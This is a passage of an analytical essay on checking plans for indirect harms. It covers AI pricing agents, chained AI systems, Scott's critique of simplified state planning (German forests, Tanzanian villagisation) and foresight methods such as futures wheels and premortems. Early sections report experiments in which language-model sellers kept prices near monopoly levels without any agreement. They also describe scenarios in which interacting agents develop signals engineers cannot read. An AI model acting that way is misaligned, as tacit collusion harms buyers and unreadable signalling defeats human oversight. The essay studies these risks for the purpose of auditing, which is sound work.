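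Lee's experiment suggests that mixing vendors and adding a fourth or fifth seller are not enough to restore competition. He tested 11 combinations of models from four companies in a market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The instructions never mentioned coordination, and the agents couldn't communicate. When all four sellers used the same model, Anthropic's Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms, Google's Gemini captured 72%, and DeepSeek's model captured 24%. OpenAI's GPT captured none, but only because its prices rose so high that customers stopped buying.

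Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Gemini tended to open with a high price and the others priced just below it, so mixed markets that included Gemini kept more of the monopoly profit than single-model markets of the same models. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly more competitive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

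Even one model can keep prices high or compete them down, depending on how it is set up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round from a full record of past prices, including the rival's. Copies of the same agent competed prices down when they worked from summaries of past results and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. The researchers conclude that an auditor needs to examine these details of the setup as well as the model and its instructions.

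A legal check may also miss the problem, because competition law generally requires an agreement between firms. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) calls such conduct deviant but not necessarily unlawful, and argues that researchers should study it before it becomes something worse.

### One system's output as another's input

Systems can also produce a bad result when each acts on the output of the one before. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed, and a database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. By the end, a passing complaint has become a formal report to her employer, even though each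 component did roughly what its maker intended.

Neumann and Singh argue that safety tests are poorly suited to catching this. Some test a model or a filter alone, so they miss its effect on the next component. Others test the finished application from outside, and may reveal a bad outcome without showing which step caused it. Each company usually sees only the part it controls, so nobody sees the whole chain. The argument is persuasive, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such chains fail.

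*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), written at the Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, develops two longer scenarios. The first is an electricity grid where AI agents trade power for households and suppliers. A favourable forecast prompts some agents to buy, others buy because the price is rising, and news reports of the rise attract more buyers until the market crashes. Meanwhile, agents that balance the grid develop their own signals, which engineers can't read. A small fault or an attacker's false signal then spreads, and nobody can diagnose it before the power fails.

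The other scenario concerns welfare benefits. One agency's AI agent labels a claimant "high risk", perhaps because of her postcode. Other agencies receive the label without the reasoning behind it. Their agents use similar data, so they reach the same conclusion, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation. Extra inspections uncover more violations, which seem to justify the label. Some claimants stop applying, the system records this as falling need, and officials cut the budget.

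From these scenarios and earlier research, Darius and colleagues identify 17 risks and sort them into seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents develop signals that people cannot read |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and becomes permanent |
| Limit (where the system eventually settles) | Agents imitate one another until they all do the same thing |
| Exit | Agents stop trusting a system and leave it |
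| Coalition-building | Sellers keep prices high without an agreement |
| Resource management | Agents use up something they all need |
| Complexification | Agents that are safe alone form an unsafe system |

The list is useful as a set of prompts, but the evidence behind its entries varies widely. Experiments and the German petrol stations support the entry on high prices without an agreement. For shared resources, the report cites an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which 15 models managed a shared stock. Even the best, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus (both now old), kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. In another experiment the report cites, a minority of agents using a different word for something could convert the whole population once the minority was large enough.

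Nobody has observed either full scenario. Darius and colleagues call the welfare case "explicitly prospective" and know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents. Parts of the welfare scenario have happened with simpler software. The Dutch government's fraud-detection system SyRI gave people risk labels that other agencies could receive, and officials used it only in poor neighbourhoods. This makes the early steps credible. The later steps, in which claimants withdraw and the budget shrinks, are successive guesses, and each one makes the full scenario less likely.

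### Conflicts that interaction removes

The examples so far are unrepresentative because the interactions all make things worse. Much of economics is about plans that appear to conflict but fit together in practice. If the port and the ferry company both intend to dredge in the same spring, their summaries together imply enough silt to kill the eelgrass. But two scheduling systems that can exchange dates might move one project to the autumn at little cost. The three ports might likewise adjust their channel plans once one of them had signed up the main shipping lines.

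Preventing systems from interacting can itself cause conflict. Darius and colleagues describe experiments by Altmann and colleagues with pairs of agents that could not communicate. When sent to collect items, the agents chased each other instead of splitting up, and they often blocked each other in a narrow passage.

Competition between selfish plans can also benefit other people. Bichler and colleagues took seven standard learning programs, each designed to maximise its own profit, and paired them in every combination in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings, so buyers paid nearly the lowest price possible. But pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to get there, which is more than a year at one price change a minute.

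Whether interaction helps depends largely on who takes part. Two dredging companies can settle a clash of dates because both lose from it. Sellers who agree on a high price also resolve a conflict, but at the expense of buyers who had no say. Markets can also push every firm towards a result that none of them chose, as in gradual disempowerment. A reviewer should therefore not count every clash between two plans as a harm, and should pay most attention to people who are affected by the outcome but have no part in the bargaining.

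### Copies, rivals and groups of plans

The easiest check is to ask what would happen if a thousand others adopted the same plan. Suppose an AI assistant advises a haulier to reach the port at 5 a.m., when the gate opens, to save an hour of queuing. The gate handles 200 lorries an hour. If 1,000 lorries follow the same advice, the last will wait five hours and the average wait will be two and a half hours.

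This check takes a few minutes, but it can reject good plans. It would count against anyone becoming a dentist, for example, because a town of only dentists would starve. The reviewer should work out how many adopters would cancel the benefit and compare that with how many are likely. The hour's saving disappears when about 400 lorries arrive at five. The advice is fine if 30 hauliers use the assistant, but if the assistant comes with the region's most popular fleet software, it should spread its recommended arrival times over the morning. The check does not account for drivers who would see the queue and change their plans, or for harms caused by different plans interacting rather than by many identical ones.

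For those, the reviewer can ask the planner to simulate the plan alongside copies of itself and rival plans. A pricing agent should face two, three and five competitors, from the same vendor and from others, with the memory and data it will have in use. The computing can be cheap. Lee made 176,000 calls to the four models, and their output would have cost about $36 at the list prices he gives, plus the cost of the input. But Keppo and colleagues, who ran their own open models, needed over 2,000 hours of computing.

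Covering every combination is harder. Four models can be distributed among four sellers in 35 ways, and Lee tested 11 of them. With ten models and ten sellers, there are 92,378. The planner has to choose a few, and should include the combination most common in the real market and the one most likely to go wrong. The simulated customers may still behave unlike real ones, and a rival can install a new model the week after the test. A good result therefore shows that the plan worked against those rivals under those conditions. A failure is more informative because it gives the planner a specific problem to fix.

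Chains need a different test, in which the planner lists every system that will receive the plan's output, feeds in a deliberate error, such as a false "high risk" label, and records how far it travels and who could correct it. This requires cooperation from companies that may regard their part as a trade secret. Neumann and Singh also warn that publishing how safety components work can help attackers, so the details may have to go to an auditor instead of the public.

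Finally, an authority can review similar plans as a group. It might collect every port proposal on the coast twice a year, or ask all the large employers in a city which model screens their applicants. That would quickly expose the forecast of 180%. However, the first applicant has to wait for the others, and the authority needs the power to demand the plans. The review can also backfire if the firms see one another's submissions. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were higher when both sellers had good data on each other, and they relate this to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, over information sharing among landlords. The authority should therefore keep the plans confidential and publish only the combined result. The review will still miss anything outside the group, such as a railway company's new inland freight terminal, which could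 take a fifth of the containers from all three ports.

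## Finding the local knowledge that simplified plans leave out

The checks so far use written records, such as permits, prices and rival plans. But people who run a port or a farm also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that many ambitious plans failed because their designers ignored this knowledge.

His argument starts with legibility, meaning how easily officials can tell from their records who lives in a place, what they own and what they produce. No record can describe a place in full, so officials write down the few facts they need, often for collecting taxes. This causes harm when they use their power to make the place match the record. Suppose one family grows grain in a field, a neighbour grazes goats on the stubble and a widow gathers the fallen fruit. A land register with one line per field lists only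 the family. Once courts enforce the register, the neighbour and the widow lose their rights.

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, such as a harbour pilot's sense of how a sandbar shifts after a storm. To show how much organisations depend on it, he points to work-to-rule strikes, in which workers follow the official rules exactly and production almost stops.

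### German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much timber their forests could supply. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, and he worked out the number of trees of each size from the nails left over. Foresters could combine such counts with tables giving the volume of a standard tree to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

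The tables left out the leaves that peasants fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine, and the undergrowth, birds and insects. Foresters then made the forests more like the tables by clearing the undergrowth and dead wood and planting trees of a single species and age, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, was a success. The wood supply recovered and even inexperienced crews could manage the trees. The second crop grew less well. With the dead wood gone, less organic matter returned to the soil, and the first spruces had apparently used up nutrients that the old mixed forest had accumulated. Pests that feed on spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten whole stands. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20% to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees,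 and schoolchildren looked after ant colonies.

That estimate compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it doesn't show that the plantations produced less timber than the forests they replaced. Foresight might not have changed the decision. Economists usually give future losses less weight than present ones, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss of $100 in 80 years counts as about $9 today. Leaving out the peasants' loss of grazing, food and medicine was worse, because that loss began at once and any villager could have described it.

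### Tanzania's planned villages

Most rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads when the country became independent in 1961. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to farm together and live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. At first he insisted that they choose this themselves. If only 7 people in a group of 20 agreed, he wrote in 1968, the village should start with 7.

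Coulson (1975), in *Peasants and Bureaucrats*, describes how Nyerere's government moved from persuading people to live in villages to forcing them. In 1970, Nyerere sent out planning teams. Many of their members lacked local experience, and the teams spent a few days at most in each village and set over-enthusiastic targets. On 6 November 1973, he announced that living in villages was an order, to be carried out by the end of 1976. Officials threatened to withhold famine relief from people who refused, and in some places officials and police pulled down or burned houses.

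Mapolu, in *Tanzania*, gives the scale:

| Date | People in villages | Share of mainland population | Average village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 531,000 | Under 5% | 271 people |
| 1974 | 2.0 million | 14% | 360 people |
| After the first full year of compulsion | 9.2 million | 60% | 1,433 people |
| 1977 | Over 13 million | 79% | 1,849 people |

Not all of these people moved, because in some areas officials just registered existing settlements. Those who did move usually went less than eight kilometres, according to *State-Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2022).

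Even a short move could ruin a farm. Officials wanted villages beside main roads. Coulson reports that in Karagwe, where the roads ran along the hilltops, they moved people up from fertile valleys, while in nearby Kibondo they moved people down from fertile hills. In Mwanza they put houses on the best cotton land. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that farmers could not cultivate permanently. Many farmers had coped with poor soil by moving their fields from time to time, which is harder to do from a large, fixed village.

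A reviewer could have predicted part of the problem with simple geometry. If a village's land forms a circle around the houses,

distance to the edge = √(families × land per family ÷ π)

If a family of five needs 20 hectares, including land left to recover, the furthest field is about 1.9 kilometres away in a village of 271 people and 4.9 kilometres away in a village of 1,849. The difference adds six kilometres to the return journey. In *The Political Economy of Agricultural Development in Kenya and Tanzania*, Johnston (1989) lists longer walks to the fields, exhausted soil near the houses, and longer trips for firewood and water among the lasting effects.

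The effect on the national harvest is harder to establish. Net imports of maize, rice and wheat rose from 13,000 tons in 1966/67 to nearly 450,000 in 1973/74, and Scott blames forced resettlement for a disastrous fall in production. But imports peaked before most of the forced moves, and fell over the next two years. Coulson attributes the maize imports of 1973 partly to drought and partly to earlier resettlement. Mapolu cites later work by Coulson in which the rainfall figures do not support drought as the cause, though Johnston still considers drought significant. Nobody has reliable figures for how much food farmers grew. The moves very likely cut harvests where officials chose bad sites, but the import figures can't show by how much.

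### Scott's four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that a full-scale disaster needs four conditions together. A clear, well-written summary can hide each of them to some extent.

| Condition | In Tanzania | How a summary can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials simplify and reorder society | Houses in straight lines beside roads | It repeats the gaps in the records |
| Planners have an uncritical faith in rational design, which Scott calls high modernism | Trust in tractors and experts over farmers | It gives confident forecasts without ranges |
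| The state is willing and able to use force | The order of 1973 | It says that families "will relocate" |
| Society is too weak to resist | A single legal party | It mentions no objections |

The simplification and the weakness of society are the hardest to detect because they appear in a summary only as omissions. If a summary mentions no objections, the plan may be popular, or people may be too frightened to object. A reviewer can often spot overconfidence in the forecasts, and can check independently whether the planner has the power to force people to comply.

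Tanzania's government silenced some of the people best placed to help it. Fifteen villages in the south-west had formed the Ruvuma Development Association and were already farming communally by choice. When officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that the crop took too much work and made no profit. The ruling party banned the association and seized its assets.

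### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner can't gather all the knowledge an economy uses. Much of it concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a haulier knows that one of her lorries will return half empty tonight, but the lorry will have left before she can report this to a ministry. Hayek argued that statistics don't solve this problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, which may matter for a particular decision.

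Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn about conditions elsewhere. Scott shares Hayek's respect for local knowledge but not his confidence in markets, which also reward uniformity. Timber merchants, for example, liked identical logs as much as the state's foresters did.

But people at a site may not see how their decisions add up, as with the sixty wetland developers, so a reviewer needs a regional total as well as local knowledge.

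### What simplification makes possible

Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often simplified plans fail. Many plans that ignored local detail may have worked well enough that nobody studied them.

Even the Tanzanian record is mixed. Carlitz and colleagues compared age groups across districts with more and less resettlement. People who had been of primary-school age during the programme identified more strongly with the nation decades later if they lived in heavily resettled districts, and the men were more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. The researchers attribute this mainly to the political lessons in the new villages' schools. The same people were more willing to accept one-party rule. A 2012 thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, one of the researchers, found better schooling and public services in resettled areas but lower household consumption. Resettled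 people therefore received some of the services Nyerere had promised, though this doesn't justify burning people's homes.

Simplified records also make good government possible, as Scott accepts. A health service can't vaccinate every child without a list of children, and a register makes it easier for people to claim a pension or a vote. Fair taxation needs records too. In seventeenth-century France, officials knew so little about incomes and land that no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. The crown made up shortfalls with forced loans and by lodging soldiers in towns, which ruined many of them. Officials could not have taxed people according to what they could afford without better records, though such records would not have ended the nobles' exemption from tax.

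Local practice can also be unjust. The custom that gives the widow fallen fruit may forbid her to own the field, a right that a land register could give her. Scott acknowledges that practical knowledge is often bound up with domination and exclusion. Local knowledge can also be wrong, as when young fishers in the Gulf of California did not know which species had once been abundant. A reviewer should treat local knowledge as evidence to check, but should give local people a say even when they are mistaken, because they will live with the result.

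### When a planner can read everything

Nineteenth-century officials simplified partly because they couldn't process anything more complicated. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, examine what changes when machine-learning systems do the sorting. These systems discard less information than a bureaucracy does. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and adjusts the groups as people watch. Such systems can also pick up patterns that people follow but can't explain.

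But the categories are harder to see and challenge. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used race, sex and neighbourhood to decide who could borrow. Anyone could see on a map which districts they refused, and residents could organise against the refusals. Individual credit scores made both harder, and some newer systems use signals as obscure as the average charge of a borrower's phone battery. Farrell and Fourcade warn that such scores can hide racial disparities without removing them.

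An AI planner could read every soil survey, complaint and satellite image of a region, so it would have less need to treat all farms alike. It could also interview thousands of farmers in their own languages, which no Tanzanian planning team had time to do. It still might not predict the effects well, and it would miss skills that people can't put into words and facts they have reason to hide, such as untaxed crops. Even if the planner no longer had to simplify its data, it would still have to fit its summary for the reviewer into two pages.

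### Asking the people who do the work

To find the unrecorded practices a plan relies on, a reviewer can borrow from the work-to-rule strike and ask what would go wrong if everyone followed the plan to the letter. In the port example, the planner says the fish need 400 hectares of eelgrass. Suppose that figure comes from years when the bay's fishers stayed away from the northern beds each spring under an unwritten agreement. If dredging closes the southern grounds, they may start fishing the northern beds in spring, and 400 hectares may no longer be enough. A biologist could miss this risk, which any of the 80 fishers could explain.

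The reviewer should also ask which local people have read the plan, what they objected to and what the planner changed as a result. The number of meetings is a poor measure of consultation. Tanzanian officials held many, but used them to lecture villagers and give instructions. If a planner consulted 12,000 tenants and reports no objections, the reviewer should phone a few of them. She should include people with little local standing, because a village leader may profit from the custom he is defending.

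A small trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to mention. After the Second World War, the British colonial government and a Unilever subsidiary set out to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) to grow peanuts. They ran no field trials and spent only nine weeks surveying the land, much of it from the air. The soil set hard in the dry season, and the rain was unreliable. By 1950, they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown.

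The trial has to use no more resources per person than the full plan could provide. In one Tanzanian pilot settlement in the 1960s, about 300 settlers had nine tractors, four bulldozers and the help of some 177 staff and labourers. Even if each settler represented a family of five, giving 13 million people the same help would have taken 78,000 tractors and about 1.5 million workers. The pilot worked as a modern farm, but planners could learn almost nothing from it about what an ordinary village could do.

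Trials also miss slow effects and those that appear only at full scale. A trial of the German spruce plantations would have looked excellent for 80 years. For the port, the planner could dredge one hectare and measure how far the silt drifts over a winter, and the fishers could choose where to put some of the instruments. That would test the forecast for the eelgrass, but it wouldn't measure the port's effect on rents in the next town.

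## Methods for listing second- and third-order consequences

A one-hectare trial can't predict those rents because they depend on a chain of other people's reactions. Planners use several methods to trace such chains on paper.

| Method | Starts with | Produces | Best at finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures wheel | One plan | Rings of consequences | Indirect effects |
| Causal loop diagram | Things that can rise or fall | A map of feedback loops | Slow and systemic effects |
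| Cross-impact analysis | Possible events and their probabilities | Revised probabilities | Interactions between plans or events |
| Scenarios | A few major uncertainties | Descriptions of different futures | Effects that depend on outside conditions |
| Delphi survey | A panel of specialists | Estimates with reasons | Effects that cross several specialisms |
| Premortem | A nearly final plan | Reasons it might fail | Problems that somebody knows about but hasn't mentioned |

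None of these methods is especially good at finding diffuse harms, because people asked to list consequences rarely mention one as small as a 40-second delay. To find such harms, a group has to ask directly who will be made slightly worse off.

### A futures wheel for benefit claims

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a graduate student in education. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) explains the procedure. A group writes the plan in the middle of a sheet of paper, asks what follows from it, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The group then sets the plan aside, asks what follows from each answer, and writes the results in a second ring. It repeats this step for a third ring. A US Forest Service guide also titled *The Futures Wheel* (Bengston, 2015) recommends groups of four to six people and advises them to finish each ring before starting the next, because following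 one chain to its end narrows their thinking.

Suppose a city plans to have an AI system sort claims for welfare benefits. The system will approve simple claims, send the rest to caseworkers, and give every claim a fraud-risk score. This invented extract from a wheel follows one chain from each of five direct effects:

| Direct effect | Second-order effect | Third-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims take 2 days instead of 20 | Fewer claimants borrow money while they wait | Fewer fall behind on rent because of loan repayments |
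| Claims from people with irregular incomes take longer | Charities teach claimants which wording the system approves | The city's records describe claimants less accurately |
| Caseworkers see only difficult claims | Trainees have no easy claims to learn from | Ten years later, few staff can run the service without the system |
| Most claimants no longer speak to a caseworker | Caseworkers refer fewer people for debt advice | More people ask for help only when they face eviction |
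| Every claim has a risk score | The housing office asks for the scores | Some tenants stop claiming money they are owed |

The city's summary would probably mention the faster payments and little else from the table. The loss of trained staff is especially easy to miss because no claimant would complain about it, and the service could run well for years until the system broke down or its supplier doubled the price.

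Glenn found that his original method sometimes produced too narrow a range of effects, since economists, for example, tend to list economic ones. His second version therefore requires the group to consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture and the environment. For the benefits plan, the areas might include claimants' health, staff skills, other city departments and small losses to large numbers of people.

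### Pruning the wheel

A full wheel soon becomes too large to study. If the group lists five consequences at each step, three rings contain

5 + 25 + 125 = 155 entries

Bengston describes a futures wheel about the ageing of forests in the northern United States that listed 5 first-order, 26 second-order and 122 third-order consequences, or 153 in total. An AI system could list as many within seconds, but someone would still have to decide which ones matter.

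The entries also become less certain with each ring. If each link in a chain of three is 70% likely given the one before, the chance that the whole chain happens is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%

A group can find every step in a chain of consequences likely and still be wrong to expect the last one. If every link in a futures wheel is 70% likely, each third-order effect has only about a 34% chance of happening. A reviewer still can't ignore the outer ring, because in a wheel with 125 third-order effects, about 43 will happen on average, although nobody can predict which ones.

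Glenn describes Peter Wagschal's "rule of unanimity", under which a group adds an effect to the futures wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. The rule keeps out wild speculation, but it also lets any member veto an unfamiliar effect. For example, a former caseworker may be the only person in the room who remembers learning the job on easy claims, and if the managers find her worry about losing those claims far-fetched, it stays off the wheel.

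Judging likelihood last is safer. After merging duplicates, the group estimates the size of each effect by multiplying the number of people by the loss or gain to each, so that a diffuse harm doesn't look trivial. It then estimates how long reversing the effect would take and how much that would cost. At this stage, the group should drop only small, easily reversed effects.

For the entries that remain, the group estimates the likelihood of each link. A busier helpline might be 90% likely and cost $50,000, for an expected cost of $45,000, and the city could fix it within a month. Losing the staff who can run the service might be only 10% likely, but rebuilding the team could take years and cost $20 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. The group should drop a large, hard-to-reverse effect only if someone can explain why one of its links would fail. If nobody can estimate the likelihood,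 the group should write "unknown" instead of "low".

### Tracing feedback

A futures wheel spreads outwards, so it can hide effects that feed back into their own cause. Glenn notes that groups sometimes spot such a loop anyway, such as more highways leading to more drivers, more congestion and then still more highways.

A group can use a causal loop diagram to look for feedback loops. The group lists things that can rise or fall and draws an arrow from each to whatever it affects. A plus sign on an arrow means the two things move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A closed loop of arrows amplifies a change if it has an even number of minus signs and dampens it if the number is odd.

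In the benefits plan, a rise in wrong risk scores leads to more complaints (plus). More complaints leave caseworkers less time to check the scores (minus), and less checking means more wrong scores (minus). Because this loop has two minus signs, errors could lead to more errors. In another loop, which limits the plan's success, faster payments attract more claims (plus), and more claims slow down payments (minus).

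The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so the first loop might double the errors or add 1%. Diagrams also don't reliably correct people's expectations, as White found in experiments with food webs. The group still needs to estimate how many complaints every hundred wrong scores would cause and how much time each complaint would take.

### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first used it in a game for Kaiser Aluminum, which gave away thousands of copies. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether an event happened. If it did, they turned over its card to see how the event changed the chances of others.

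*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the full method, in which experts choose 10 to 40 possible events and estimate the probability of each. They then estimate how each event's probability would change if any one of the others happened.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the city will close its walk-in benefit offices. If it does, experts see a 35% chance that many older people will stop claiming. If the offices stay open, they put the chance at 10%. The overall probability that many older people will stop claiming is

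0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.20

The AI plan says nothing about offices, but a city that handles most claims automatically has less reason to keep them open. If the plan raises the chance of closure to 80%, the probability becomes

0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30

The plan has raised the risk from 20% to 30% through a decision that another committee might make years later.

The method can also expose contradictions in an expert's estimates. If closure is 40% likely and the fall in claims is 20% likely overall, the chance of the fall given closure can't exceed 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 50%. An expert who says 60% implies that both events will happen in 24% of possible futures, although she expects the fall in only 20%. She has to change one of her estimates. Gordon considers this kind of learning one of the method's main benefits.

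With more events, a computer does the calculation. It picks an event at random, determines by chance whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and repeats this until it has covered every event. After many runs, each event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

In cross-impact analysis, collecting the estimates is harder than doing the computation. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon warns that the chances of "falling asleep before completion are high". The method considers events only in pairs, so it can miss an effect that requires three events to happen together. Gordon also calls it "unproved" that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

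### Scenarios, Delphi surveys and premortems

To write scenarios, a group starts with uncertainties that the planner can't control. For the benefits plan, these might be whether a recession doubles the number of claims and whether the system's supplier stays in business. The group describes how each of the four possible combinations would develop, then tests the plan in it. If a recession comes and the supplier fails, the city will have twice as many claims and too few staff who know how to decide them. A group that imagines only the expected future could easily miss that problem.

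The Millennium Project's *Structural Analysis* describes a version of the method by the French planner Michel Godet, in which experts estimate simple and conditional probabilities and the scenarios are chosen from the most probable combinations. This helps keep the scenarios coherent, but it could exclude the recession with the failed supplier, the scenario from which the city would learn most about its plan. At least one scenario should therefore be unlikely but severe.

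A Delphi survey collects specialists' judgments without a meeting. A coordinator sends them questions, summarises their anonymous answers and reasons, and lets them revise their answers over several rounds. The result is a set of estimates and the remaining disagreements. For the benefits plan, a housing officer might know how her department would use the risk scores, while a debt adviser might know why tenants would then stop claiming.

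Glenn suggests using a Delphi panel to build a futures wheel, perhaps with larger ovals for the effects that more people name. An effect that only one specialist foresaw would then get the smallest oval. The coordinator should circulate that specialist's reasons before anyone assumes the effect is unimportant.

In a premortem, a team explains a failure that hasn't happened. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a procedure in which the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and the members take turns reading one reason aloud until they have covered them all. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

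In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

A plan can also achieve its goals while harming other people, so a reviewer looking for indirect effects should ask what could go wrong even if the plan succeeds. She might say, "The system works and the city has saved money, but ten years later the council regrets buying it. What happened?"

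### More reasons or better forecasts

Popular accounts often exaggerate the evidence for premortems. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found only that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it as certain. The study did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the extra ones may have been bad. Klein cited it as showing that imagining an event as having already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Imaginary Time Travel as a Leadership Tool* repeats Klein's claim.

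Several later tests measured confidence. Collins summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports that a premortem lowered confidence among 53 students judging a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment, groups lowered their confidence no more than individuals did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought, and these measurements can't establish whether it is.

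*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less confident, but had the side effect of making them more inclined to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Participants were also no more likely to act to improve their results.

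An experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) comes closer to testing whether premortems find what planners miss. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others brainstormed, all for 45 minutes, and senior academics judged the risks they listed. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding serious problems that the planners of a real project had missed. The experiment used a single scenario about a technical project, so the result may not extend to effects on a housing market or a benefits office.

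Reports from practice are favourable but harder to interpret. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited them with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. This evidence, too, is about finding risks rather than forecasting which ones will happen.

Researchers have tested directly whether scenarios improve forecasts, with mixed results. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that less than an hour of scenario training a year improved accuracy by around 10% in a multi-year forecasting tournament on world events. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which compares the probabilities people state with what happens. Training in probability helped about as much, and the scenario training also taught some rules of probability, so imagining different futures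 may not explain the gain.

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, surveyed more than 6,000 American firms and randomly assigned some to consider scenarios before predicting their sales for the next three months. Considering scenarios did not make the forecasts more accurate. Asking owners to look up their recent sales helped slightly, raising the share of forecasts within 10% of the true figure by 2 percentage points.

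In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019) studied outcomes closer to a policy's indirect effects than three-month sales are. In December 2015, they asked 40 students in Turkey to imagine that the government had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write down what might follow within six months. The government imposed such a ban a few weeks later. On average, 45% of the students' forecasts were accurate, and students who made more forecasts were no less accurate. This gives some support to listing consequences freely and pruning later. But the study had no comparison group, and some forecasts were vague, such as an unspecified effect on unemployment.

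Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi surveys and found that Delphi panels beat a simple average of individual judgments in 12 of 16 comparisons, though they didn't consistently beat other structured group methods. Glenn and Bengston give examples of futures wheels but don't compare the listed effects with what later happened.

### From a list to a decision

The results of all these methods depend on who takes part. Five managers from the benefits office would understand the claims process, but they may never have waited 20 days for rent money. Bengston recommends including non-specialists and people from different backgrounds. The city could invite claimants, a debt adviser and a former caseworker.

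Officials may resist opening up the process. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems on government strategy, warn that the results may leak to the press and that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They therefore ran theirs in a trusted group and kept no written record. That may make officials more candid, but members of a trusted group are likely to share an outlook, and an outside reviewer would have no record to examine. As a compromise, the city could record the effects and its response to each without recording who raised them.

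A vivid story can also make a reviewer overconfident. Wicke and colleagues cite research suggesting that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is. Reviewers can correct for this by writing a probability beside each link in the story and multiplying the probabilities before anyone repeats it.

Even a good list is useless if no decision depends on it. In Klein's procedure, the project manager decides what to do with the reasons, but she may have little incentive to act on harm to another department or to the city's tenants. The reviewer should therefore receive the pruned list with the summary and ask the planner to respond to each entry by changing the plan, giving evidence against the effect or agreeing to measure it. To prevent the loss of trained staff, for example, the city could send one simple claim in ten to trainees before anyone sees the system's answer. The trainees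 would learn the job, and comparing their decisions with the system's would help reveal its mistakes.

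## Applying the checks to leaded gasoline, CFCs and DDT

Leaded gasoline, CFCs and DDT each sold for decades before people understood their wider effects, so they are a test of the checks described so far. The makers gave a favourable account of each product, and governments and buyers had to decide whether to accept that account, although no agency approved the products the way one approves a port.

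### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline prevented knock, the badly timed burning that limited the power of car engines. The additive cost about a penny per gallon of gasoline, and leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

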